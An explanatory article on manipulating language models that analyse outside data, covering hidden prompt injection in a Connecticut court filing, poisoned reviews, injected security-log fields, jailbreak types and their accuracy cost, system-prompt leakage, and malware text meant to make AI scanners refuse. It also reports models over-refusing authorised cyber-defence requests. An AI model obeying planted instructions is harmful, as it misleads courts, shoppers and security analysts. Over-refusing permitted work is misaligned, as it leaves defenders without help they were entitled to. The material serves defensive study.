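# Jailbreaking and manipulation of language models that analyse data

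## How an outsider can influence a model that analyses data

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Organisations use such models to analyse material that comes from outside. For example, security teams use them to sort alerts, employers to rank applicants, and shops to summarise customer reviews. The people who write this material often gain if the analysis goes wrong, as when a weak applicant is ranked highly or an intruder's log entries look routine. A channel is any route by which such a person can get content to the model or into the data it learned from. An outsider rarely needs a stolen password to use one, because the organisation has usually asked for the material itself.

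On 24 July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was suing a bariatric surgery group in a Connecticut court without a lawyer, filed a motion containing hidden text. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026) reports that he put several passages in white three-point type and addressed them to any AI model that might process the document. He instructed the model to make its output agree with the filing. He also instructed it to treat an earlier ruling by the court's clerk as an error and correct it in his favour, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026).

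A person spotted the hidden text by eye, though accounts differ on who it was. According to the law firm, Judge Walter Spader Jr. noticed odd stretches of blank space while reading the docket on paper; 404 Media credits someone working for the court. The court ordered Elliott to explain himself, but he kept hiding text in later filings, including a joke on the morning of the hearing. On 6 August the judge took away his right to file electronically. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision at length. The judge wrote that a filer who hides a command in a document tries to have the system treat it "as though it had come from the system’s operator".

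The hidden text changed no ruling because the court does not use AI to review filings, but the judge still punished the attempt. Other readers were at greater risk. Harris Beach Murtha points out that opposing lawyers now routinely put incoming documents through AI tools, and that they could not tell from a skewed summary why it was skewed. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* recounts that a Brazilian labour court had already sanctioned attorneys in May 2026 over similar white text, which targeted an AI tool that the court used for its docket.

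### One sequence of tokens

Suppose a shop has a model summarise 1,000 customer reviews of a kettle, and a competing kettle-maker has written some of them. The model receives three pieces of text: an instruction from the operator (the shop, which sets the model its task) to summarise the reviews fairly, a question from the user (a shopper) about whether the kettle is any good, and the reviews themselves. Software joins these end to end and splits the result into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model uses the whole sequence, including the competitor's reviews, to compute which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the summary is complete.

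The model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time, called its context window. If the reviews do not fit, the software first searches a data store or the web for the ones that seem relevant and adds only those. This step, called retrieval, gives the competitor a second target, the search itself, because a review can influence the model only if the search finds it.

Developers usually mark the parts of the sequence with tags. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes how these tags divide the text into roles for the operator, the user and data retrieved by tools, each with a different degree of authority. When the model correctly perceives a web page as data, it ignores commands on the page however the attacker words them. But the tags are in the same stream as the rest of the text. The model learned to follow them in training, and no separate mechanism enforces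 them when it fails to do so.

Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers have largely fixed. For years attackers typed fragments of SQL, the language of database queries, into web forms, and databases ran them. The fix was the parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the instruction and the user's text separately, so the database engine can never interpret the text as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting the same fix for language models. He writes that inside a language model there is only ever the "next token", and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever remove the weakness completely.

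Experiments from 2024 support his view of the models of that time. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions from data. Putting instructions in the operator's slot and data in the user's slot did not separate them reliably, and neither rewording the prompts nor further training produced a model that did so and remained useful. *ASIDE* (2025) traces part of the problem to a very early step, in which an ordinary model converts a word into the same list of numbers whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data. Developers have since trained their models harder against injected commands. This usefully reduces the number of successful attacks, but it only gives the model a tendency to resist them and does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data.

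Text extraction makes the problem worse because it removes most formatting before the text reaches the model. A tool that extracts text from a PDF copies the characters whatever their colour or size. Elliott's white passages would have reached a model in the same form as his visible argument, while a lawyer reading the same file could have missed them.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The name dates from 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* told the "nearly true story" of a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. It would also write debugging output to any file that a user named. One user named the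 billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

Every line of the compiler did what its programmer intended, but the compiler had two authorities, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, references that each identify one file and carry permission to write to it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would then have needed to give it a capability for that file, which he did not have.

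In the kettle case, the authority is the shop's reputation. Few shoppers would care what a rival manufacturer thinks of the kettle, but many will believe the shop's own summary, so a reviewer who gets a sentence into that summary makes the sentence more credible. David C argues that a language model is a worse deputy than the compiler, an "inherently confusable" one, because engineers cannot repair it the way they could repair the compiler. He recommends that they limit what a deceived model can do, and that they not use a model where an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk.

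### Users, authors and suppliers of data

The attacks differ in who carries them out, and a jailbreak normally comes from the user. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give output its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a visitor to the shop's site might persuade the assistant to explain how to make something dangerous. This doesn't involve the reviews, and the shop's summaries may still be sound.

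In prompt injection, someone who writes a document that the model will later read (an author) places content in it to make the model depart from the task its operator set. If the content includes a command to the model, as Elliott's did, the precise term is instruction injection. Data injection also comes from an author but contains no command. It works because the model takes the planted content as evidence, and the model may be doing exactly what the operator asked.

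Poisoning is planting content in a document store or a training set so that it affects later answers. The attacker supplies data to an organisation, which may or may not know that it is collecting data from them. The competitor's reviews poison the shop's document store if the assistant retrieves them six months later to answer a question about kettle safety. They poison a training set if a developer gathers them from the web and a future model repeats their claims without the reviews in its input. Poisoning is hard to trace because of the long delay between planting the content and its effect on an answer.

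These definitions overlap. A jailbreak in which the user imitates the operator is also an injection, though *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* notes that jailbreaking as a whole is broader than that. Users can also be suppliers. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, cites an attack on agents, which are models that can act through tools such as a database query. An ordinary user could plant records in the agent's long-term memory just by typing questions, and the planting succeeded 98.2% of the time. Chu objects to sorting threats by type, because one label can cover attacks that need defences in quite different places, and instead sorts them by the component they target and how long they take. The types are still useful to a reader who mainly wants to know whom to distrust, provided that the actor and the channel are specified for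 each.

The term prompt injection dates from 2022, and researchers at first assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of attacks by someone who has no direct access to the system and instead leaves text where the model is likely to find it. They named this indirect prompt injection. The attacker can plant the text on a web page or in a code repository and wait for the model to retrieve it, or can send it directly, for example by e-mailing someone whose assistant reads the inbox. A user can also introduce the text unknowingly by copying a passage from the attacker's site and pasting it into a chat.

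Greshake and colleagues found that attackers could use planted text to commit some version of nearly all the familiar computer crimes: data theft, fraud, intrusion, self-spreading malware, false summaries, and making a service useless. They demonstrated attacks on code-completion tools and on Bing's chat system, which ran on GPT-4, and found that text invisible to a visitor could affect the model when it read the page. These qualitative demonstrations showed that the attacks could work on a product in public use, but left it to later studies to measure how often they work.

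### Three ways to change a summary

Suppose first that all 1,000 kettle reviews are genuine. Eight hundred buyers are satisfied and 200 are not. The most common complaint is noise, mentioned in 100 reviews. A good summary reports that four in five buyers like the kettle and that some find it loud. The competitor has at least three ways to change that summary.

The competitor can write a command into one of the thousand reviews, telling the model to report that buyers advise against the kettle. If the model follows it, the 999 honest reviews have no effect on the report. The competitor doesn't have to work out the details, because Greshake and colleagues observed that a model given only a goal could find its own means, such as running further searches for evidence to support the injected claim or being selective about the sources it displayed. However, a command works only if the model follows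 it, and it is relatively easy to spot because it is out of place in a kettle review.

An outsider can influence the model by stating a false fact. Suppose a shop uses a model to summarise reviews of a kettle, and one review falsely says that the manufacturer has recalled it because the base overheats. The review contains no instruction, but a careful model may well give the claim prominence, since one report of a fire risk matters more than a hundred complaints about noise. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent this, because the false claim is data. The shop would have to check it against another source, such as the manufacturer's notices.

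The competitor can instead rely on volume. It posts 250 fake reviews complaining of leaks, which displace 250 genuine ones from the thousand that the model reads. If the remaining 750 keep the old proportions, 600 are positive and 150 are negative. The model now counts 600 satisfied buyers and 400 unhappy ones, so measured satisfaction drops from 80% to 60%. Leaks, with 250 mentions, have overtaken noise, which has 75. Each fake review might pass inspection on its own, and the model's arithmetic is correct, but the sample no longer represents the shop's buyers. The shop will learn more from purchase records than from rereading the reviews.

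### Exposure, lost accuracy and bias

A successful attack can do three kinds of damage, and a defence against one may do little about the others.

Exposure means that the model reveals a secret or a weakness. The shop may store customers' addresses next to their reviews, and a command could direct the model to copy them into a public summary. A command could also make the model reveal the rules by which the shop filters fake reviews, which would help the competitor write better ones. Elliott's defence of his filing also describes a kind of exposure. He told 404 Media that the hidden text was an "audit", because a reaction to it would show him that an AI had processed the document. The judge did not find this credible, but a text that did what Elliott described would have exposed something about the court.

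Lost accuracy means more errors in any direction, while bias means errors that consistently favour one side. An average accuracy figure does not distinguish the two. If the shop's summaries misstate satisfaction by ten points, up as often as down, every shopper is a little worse informed and no manufacturer gains. If they are wrong by only five points but always understate satisfaction with the same kettle, the competitor gains.

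Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, gave models short clips of surgery and asked whether there was bleeding. They overlaid a false notice that there was no bleeding on ten clips where it was visible, and a false notice that there was some on ten clips without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant of the four models, fell from 100% correct to 77% on the first set and from 90% to 67% on the second. Its average over both sets fell from 95% to 72%, but this average doesn't show that whoever wrote the notice chose the direction of the errors. Qwen 2.5-VL fell from 70% to 3% on the clips without bleeding. Ten clips a set is a small sample, and the models were from 2024 and 2025, but all four shifted in the attacker's direction on both sets.

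### Attack success and the baseline

Studies usually summarise an attack with an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's chosen outcome occurs. This figure means little without a baseline, which is the result on the same task with no manipulation. Suppose the competitor's command gets the model to advise against the kettle in 60 runs out of 100. With four in five buyers satisfied, the untouched reviews might lead to that advice in 2 runs out of 100, so the command would have raised the rate by 58 percentage points. If the kettle were a bad one, the untouched reviews might lead to the same advice in 55 runs, and the command would have added only 5 points.

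404 Media ran into this difficulty with Elliott's motion. Its reporters uploaded the document to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, and ChatGPT ruled against him. When they asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. The attack failed in this one trial, but nobody ran the motion without the hidden passages, and a motion this weak might have lost anyway. The model's account of its own reasoning doesn't settle what influenced it either. A fair test would submit both versions many times and compare the rulings.

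For a similar reason, evaluating a defence requires a second figure besides the detection rate, which is the share of malicious items that the model labels malicious. A filter that labels all 1,000 reviews malicious detects all 250 of the competitor's, but it also throws out the 750 honest ones.

An outsider's instructions can reach a model through images as well as ordinary text. Hospitals receive many scans from outside, for instance on disc from external radiologists. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked four models to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, first without any added instruction, as a baseline, and then with an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They either typed the instruction into the prompt or wrote it into the picture itself, in some versions so faintly or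 so small that a doctor would probably overlook it.

| Model | Cancers missed, no injection | Cancers missed, with injection | Attack success rate as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

Reka Core missed the most cancers under attack, but it already missed 41% of them without the injection. The injection raised GPT-4o's miss rate by more. Clusmann and colleagues define attack success as roughly the difference between the miss rates with and without the injection, whereas a study that counted every miss under attack would report a 92% success rate against Reka Core. Success rates from different studies can therefore be far apart, or close together, only because of how each study defines success. Every image showed a cancer, so the experiment could measure missed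 tumours but not false alarms. All four models date from 2024, so the percentages are of little use for judging current ones.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a seller can influence a shopper's AI assistant by controlling only the text attached to its own product. The seller adds general directions telling the assistant to keep the product in view, relate it to what the shopper wants and offer help with the next step. The text contains no lies about the products and no information about the shopper, whose needs the assistant already knows. The assistant, GPT-5, faced 144 shopping and planning decisions twice, once with neutral text from the seller and once with the directions added. Each decision offered three suitable candidates, so the neutral runs measure how often shoppers would choose the seller's product anyway. The directions raised the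 share of shoppers who explicitly chose that product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. Six language models took turns as the shopper, and real customers may be harder to influence.

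## Jailbreaks and the accuracy of the answers they obtain

Developers train a model to refuse much as they train its other behaviours. They give it examples of requests it should turn down, paired with refusals, and adjust it until a refusal is the likely response to any similar request. No separate code enforces a list of forbidden topics. The model still has the knowledge the developer wants to withhold, and an unusual input can overcome its tendency to refuse.

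*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 analysis that traces jailbreaks to two faults in safety training. The first is competing objectives. The model has also learned to be helpful and to follow instructions, and a user can word a request so that these aims conflict with refusing. The second is mismatched generalisation, which means that the model's abilities extend further than its safety training. For example, it may be able to read a cipher but have seen few refusals written in one.

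Large developers therefore add classifiers, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block anything that looks dangerous. Like the model, a classifier has learned from examples, so it also makes mistakes.

Attackers use a few broad types of jailbreak and often combine them. In role play, the user gives the model a character or a story in which answering seems acceptable. Rewording and encoding disguise the request, for instance by putting it in a less common language or a cipher. In multi-turn persuasion, the user works up to the request over many messages. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the context window with invented examples of a model answering similar requests. In automated search, a program tries many versions of an input and keeps the ones that come closest to working.

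### A test with known answers

The answers that jailbreaks obtain may be poor. Their quality is hard to check for dangerous requests, because judging a bomb design takes expertise and outside researchers rarely have an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse questions that have known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset, and competition mathematics at several levels of difficulty.

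The researchers induced the refusals in three ways. For Llama 3.1 models of three sizes, they forbade the topic in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). They also trained the two smaller Llamas to refuse it, after which the middle one, with 70 billion parameters, refused 95.5% of the word problems. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on Anthropic's safety training. They had another model rewrite the word problems to be about counting bombs or drugs, and Haiku refused 92.8% of these. As a baseline for Haiku, they used similar problems about unicorns and magic potions, which are just as odd but harmless.

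Nikolić and colleagues then applied eight jailbreaks. They recorded how often each one got an answer and, among those answers, how many were correct. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that goes missing:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy of the jailbroken answers) ÷ baseline accuracy

The unrestricted 70-billion-parameter Llama solved 93.9% of the word problems. In the attack called PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the first one answers. When Llama was instructed to refuse through its system prompt, about 8 in every 100 answers obtained with PAIR were correct, a relative drop of 91%. The largest relative drop in the study was 92%.

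Accuracy barely fell when the researchers instead countered the ban in the system prompt, retrained the model to answer, or used many-shot jailbreaking. This rules out refusal training having destroyed the model's ability to answer correctly. How often a method got answers also did not clearly predict how accurate they were. In one setting, many-shot jailbreaking got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions, but those answers were about as accurate as usual. With Haiku, PAIR and a similar attack called TAP got answers to over 99% of the problems, and the loss of accuracy across methods reached 26%.

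One of the rewritten problems asked how much more one drug courier had earned than another after 20 shipments. The correct answer was 20 kilograms. The jailbroken model showed its working in detail but split the shipments wrongly between two rates of pay and arrived at 7. Someone who didn't know the answer would have had to redo the calculation to notice the mistake. A study that counts every answer as a success would have counted this one. *How Real is Your Jailbreak* (2026) argues that the usual scoring systematically overstates success for this reason, and it puts incorrect, unhelpful and irrelevant answers in separate categories.

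### Why the loss varies, and what happens on newer models

Rewriting a request can obscure the question with new material. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to change only the context, not the question, but accuracy still fell sharply. Ciphers require the model to decode the question before it can reason about it. Retraining and many-shot examples leave the question unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to five Claude models answering multiple-choice science questions, mostly on biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting and kept the best score, to mimic a determined attacker. The table gives accuracy for the weakest model and for the strongest, which ran at its maximum thinking effort.

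| Test | Haiku 4.5, no jailbreak | Haiku 4.5, average under jailbreak | Opus 4.6, no jailbreak | Opus 4.6, average under jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Biosecurity (WMDP Bio) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology (VCT Text) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
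| Gene cloning (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

On average, jailbreaks reduced Haiku's accuracy by 33.1% and Opus's by 7.7%. Most of Opus's loss was on the cloning questions, which are already long and become extremely long in cipher. Across all the models, jailbreaks that added more text reduced accuracy more. In a sample of transcripts from three models, successful decoding was closely associated with correct answers, and Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku could not.

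This result may not contradict the 2025 study, in which the largest Llama lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones, because the 28 jailbreaks leave out PAIR and TAP, which were among those that reduced accuracy most in 2025. All 28 are fixed templates that need no second model to write them. Zhu and colleagues also asked harmless questions that the models had no reason to refuse, so they measured the effect of the disguise alone and assumed that the result carries over to dangerous requests. They provide good evidence that strong models now cope well with ciphers, at least for Claude. It is not yet known whether repeated rewriting still ruins the answers of a 2026 model.

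Jailbreaks may reduce accuracy more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 biology research tasks to an agent running on a version of Opus 4.6 that does not refuse. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40%. This figure is rough because the agent only partly followed the instruction to stay in cipher throughout.

### A forced answer in an analysis system

People with an honest purpose also have reasons to jailbreak a model. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition and found that models refused 12.2% of the time. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them.

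A security analyst who gets such a refusal may reword the request until the model answers. That answer may be worse than if the model had not refused, and the analyst can't tell this from the answer itself. The analyst could check by trying the same wording on files whose correct classification the team already knows. Nikolić and colleagues did roughly this with arithmetic.

A user's successful jailbreak is also weak evidence that text in a document could manipulate the model. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) warns that success at jailbreaking, prompt injection or extracting a system prompt does not establish success at the other two. A user sees each refusal and can try again, whereas a job applicant usually submits one résumé and never sees the model's output. A model that resists every jailbreak might still obey a line in a résumé telling it to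 rank the applicant first, because ranking someone first is an ordinary task that developers don't train models to refuse.

### What developers report

Developers publish the results of safety tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. A jailbreak figure in a system card applies to the model together with the safeguards running during the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model offered in two configurations. Fable, the general-use configuration, has additional safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a result for Fable can't be assumed to hold for Mythos.

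Comparing developers is harder still because they don't all run the same tests. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, would like every laboratory to run all the tests that any of them runs. OpenAI offers selected researchers a bounty for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. This can uncover serious weaknesses, but it doesn't produce a rate that a buyer could compare with another company's.

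A published blocking rate can omit important information even when the test is sound. Zhu and colleagues put 25 harmful biology requests through their jailbreaks and counted how many of the exchanges Anthropic's classifier failed to block. Most of the jailbreaks got almost nothing past it, but an automated search called Boundary Point Jailbreaking got 92% to 100% past it, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. An average over all the methods would have hidden this result. The blocking rate also didn't measure accuracy, so the researchers had to measure it separately. Such a rate also doesn't cover instructions in documents, for which developers publish separate figures, or harmless records that a safeguard wrongly blocks.

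### Leaked instructions

Some users want the system prompt. It can contain passwords, internal policies and details of the tools connected to the model, and in a hiring system it might contain the scoring criteria. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* counts word-for-word copies as leaks, along with paraphrases that keep the same meaning and reconstructions that a user pieces together over several exchanges.

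*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs vulnerable to having their instructions extracted. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions. The figure doesn't show how many of those instructions contained anything worth stealing.

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) gives two examples of prompt leaks with further consequences. In Windsurf, a coding agent, an attacker could use logic revealed by the leaked prompt to misuse a poorly protected web-reading tool and obtain sensitive configuration files. Crafted inputs could also make an e-mail assistant reveal its system prompt and bypass controls on what it executed, which exposed data.

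Neither example involves scoring criteria, so the evidence for the danger of leaking them is indirect. The danger resembles that of leaking the shop's filter rules. An applicant who learns that the system gives ten points for a particular certificate can claim to have it, without needing a hidden command. The applicant must see the model's output to learn this, so the risk is highest where outsiders can query the system, where the operator publishes its answers, or where an agent can send information out.

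### Text that makes a model refuse

An attacker can also benefit from a refusal if it means that nobody examines a record. In June 2026, *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) described a new sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through packages of shared JavaScript code. The infected file opened with text resembling classified documents about weapons. This text was meant to trigger a safeguard so that an AI scanner would stop before giving a verdict, and it did not claim that the file was safe.

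SC Media's *mini shai hulud hades variant affects 23 pypi package versions* reports that researchers at the security company Socket found infected Python packages containing text that asked for help with biological and nuclear weapons. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an explanation that the text is in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program but a language model reads.

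Cohen, a researcher at the security vendor JFrog, gave his malware sample to several models. Claude refused to analyse it however he submitted the file, and Gemini refused through its API but not in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text. In the blocked runs, Cohen saw the model start to describe the malicious code before a refusal replaced its analysis. He concludes that a safeguard around the model caused the refusals and that the model itself had not been fooled. The test was informal, and Cohen does not say how many times he repeated it. He expects the results to change as companies adjust their safeguards.

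*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) had reported a different result two months earlier. In seven tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was given code with planted text that did nothing when the program ran, including text about weapons, and it identified the text as dead code or a prompt injection. Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 each refused in all three runs when the code contained readable functions that behaved like real malware. These samples are far too small to give a rate, and differences in wording or safeguards may explain why the result differs from Cohen's. Attackers are trying the technique, but Cohen reports no case in which a company missed the worm because of it.

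Researchers had anticipated the problem. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that a single planted document could make a retrieval system refuse to answer a particular question, although its automated method produced documents that were easy to detect. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers could trigger false alarms in safeguards to block legitimate users' requests.

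Anthropic published a test string that always made Claude refuse, so that developers could check how their software handled a refusal. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that anyone who could get the string into a log, a support ticket or a stored document could halt Claude's analysis. If the software kept the string in the conversation history, every later request would fail too. Anthropic had patched this by May 2026.

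How much harm a refusal does depends on the software that receives it. Olejnik warns in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that a forced stop can look like a normal completion, so that nobody notices the auditing model has run no tools and collected no evidence. Cohen advises treating a refusal as a missing result and passing the file to a conventional scanner or a person. He would also count the planted text as a warning sign, since an honest package has no reason to contain it.

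## Security logs written in part by the attacker

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of intrusion. Servers, laptops and firewalls each keep a log, a running record of events such as logins and web requests. Software gathers the logs in one searchable store and raises an alert when an event matches a detection rule.

An analyst then closes the alert or passes it to a more experienced colleague. Security teams call this first sorting triage. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, put the load at tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are real compromises. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, sort the alerts of a real security operations centre into the three groups in their title. A benign trigger is legitimate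 activity that matches a rule. If an analyst mistakes a true attack for a benign trigger and closes the alert, it may never be reviewed again.

Language models can take over some of the reading. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to models over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help interpreting raw records and wording their reports, and they made the decisions themselves.

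### What an intruder can write in a log

A program usually produces a log entry by filling the gaps in a fixed sentence. Luo, Piet and Wagner (2026), in *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs*, give the example of SSH, a program for logging in to a computer remotely. Its entry for a successful login has gaps for the login method, username, network address and port number. The entry for a failed login can contain the username somebody tried, which can be almost any text because that person doesn't need an account.

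Web requests give an attacker more room to write text. A visitor's software sends the address of the requested page and the name of the browser, and the server normally records both unchanged. A query for a domain name also puts that name in a log. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) adds the example of cloud storage, where whoever writes or requests a file chooses the name that the log records. The server supplies the time and the network address of the connection, so an intruder can't write a sentence in those fields.

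Suppose an intruder wants to know whether a company's website passes visitors' text straight to its database. The intruder requests a page with a fragment of SQL in the web address and, in the field that identifies the browser, a sentence claiming that the company's security team approved the test. The web server writes both into one log entry and sends a copy to the central store, where a rule matches the SQL and raises an alert. Later, an analyst asks the centre's assistant to summarise the morning's suspicious web traffic. The software retrieves the entry, and the model reads the SQL together with the false claim. If the attack works, the summary describes the request as an approved test.

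The same log record contains both the evidence of the intrusion and the intruder's attempt to explain it away. The intruder needs no separate way to deliver the planted text, because the security team logs hostile requests on purpose. Filtering is also harder than it is for a shop removing suspicious reviews, because discarding a suspicious log entry means losing evidence.

Some planted text never reaches the model. Logging software may shorten or reformat a field, and Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference, tests which fields survive processing by a production system. The search that retrieves log entries for the model can also miss the planted one. *The blind sentinel*, by the Emerging Evaluations Project, describes 2,250 trials of a log summariser on five small open models. In some conditions the search never returned the planted entry, so the attack's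 zero success rate there is not evidence that the models resisted it.

### Forty-eight combinations on one model

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) assumed an intruder who has no password, cannot see the model's answers, and knows only that some model will read the logs. For each test they generated 120 malicious and 80 harmless log entries and planted text in one attacker-written field of every malicious entry. The model, gpt-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2024), had one of three tasks: label the entry, summarise it, or recommend a response.

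They tried four classes of planted text:

- A direct override tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions.
- A persona attack claims to come from someone with authority, such as a security administrator, who has already cleared the event.
- Context manipulation imitates the formatting around the entry, so that the entry appears to end and a verdict appears to follow.
- An obfuscated payload makes a command look like encoded or machine-generated text.

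The study tested each class on four versions of the system. The naive version had no defence. The second marked every field as untrusted data. The other two did the same, but one also used a filter to replace suspicious phrases, and the other restricted the output to a few fixed forms. With four classes and three tasks, this made 48 combinations.

| Defence | Persona attack on labels | Context manipulation on summaries | Average over all attacks and tasks |
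|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Fields marked as untrusted | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Marking and phrase filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Marking and fixed output forms | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

Direct overrides never got a malicious entry labelled benign, even with no defence, and neither did obfuscated payloads. These failures also supply something the experiment otherwise lacks. Every malicious entry contained planted text, so there is no ordinary baseline, but the model labelled none of the 120 entries benign when the text was ineffective. Its miss rate without manipulation was therefore probably close to zero, and nearly all of the 68% is due to the persona attack. (A clumsy override might have made the entry look more suspicious than it would have otherwise, so this isn't certain.)

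Fixed output forms performed best on average but let through more than twice as many persona attacks on labels as marking alone. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the restriction applies after the model has read the false claim. They suggest that giving the model fewer answers to choose from leads it to label more of the doubtful cases as benign.

The averages make all of the defences look better than they are, because they include attacks that hardly ever worked. These made up half of the total, and an intruder has no reason to use them. With fixed output forms, the best attack on each task still succeeded 33% of the time on labels, 38% on summaries and 20% on recommendations. When an attack on a recommendation succeeded, the model advised doing nothing about a real attack.

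### Why a summary bends more easily than a label

To label a log entry, the model picks from a short list of labels, and a fragment of SQL in a web address is a fairly clear sign of which one applies. Summarising the log involves many small decisions about which events to mention, how much space to give them and how certain to sound. Planted text can shift any of these decisions, and the resulting summary may still contain no false statements.

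When Pandey and Bhujang tested context manipulation with no defence, they counted no summaries with an explicit verdict of benign, but 96% left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitor that searched summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these. The exact split is somewhat uncertain, because the only manipulated summary printed in the paper calls the traffic benign.

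Scoring could explain part of the difference between the tasks, because a softened summary counts as a success for the attacker but a softened label ("suspicious" instead of "malicious") does not. However, softened labels were rare, at under 8% in every condition. Counting them would raise the success rate of context manipulation on undefended labels from 17% to at most 25%, still far below 96%.

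With no defence, attacks succeeded more often on summaries (38% on average) than on labels (21%). Persona attacks were an exception, and succeeded more often on labels (68%) than on summaries (49%).

An analyst will find it hard to tell a manipulated summary from a poor one. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* also cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or got facts wrong with no attacker involved. Security staff seem to worry more about using models for detection than for summaries. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 practitioners, found that most valued models for reports and summaries of threat intelligence, while a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. That division is sensible if the danger is accidental error, but a summary of logs written in part by an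 attacker can also mislead the person who makes the decision.

### Why another study found 83%

Two months later, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) reported much higher success rates in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. They tested three models in production use on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. The attacks had four goals: hiding activity, causing false alarms, extracting information and taking over the model's output. With no defence, they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most. Attacks that split the planted text across several entries succeeded 76.4% of the time, and a filter that checks entries one by one may miss them. Input filtering, firmer instructions and output checks together cut the success rate by 90.4%, to 8.4%.

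The comparable average from Pandey and Bhujang is 26.6%, less than a third as high. Much of this gap may come from what each study includes in its average. Without direct overrides and obfuscated payloads, the undefended average on gpt-4o-mini rises to about 50%, and context manipulation of summaries reaches 96%, higher than any figure Karanjai and colleagues report.

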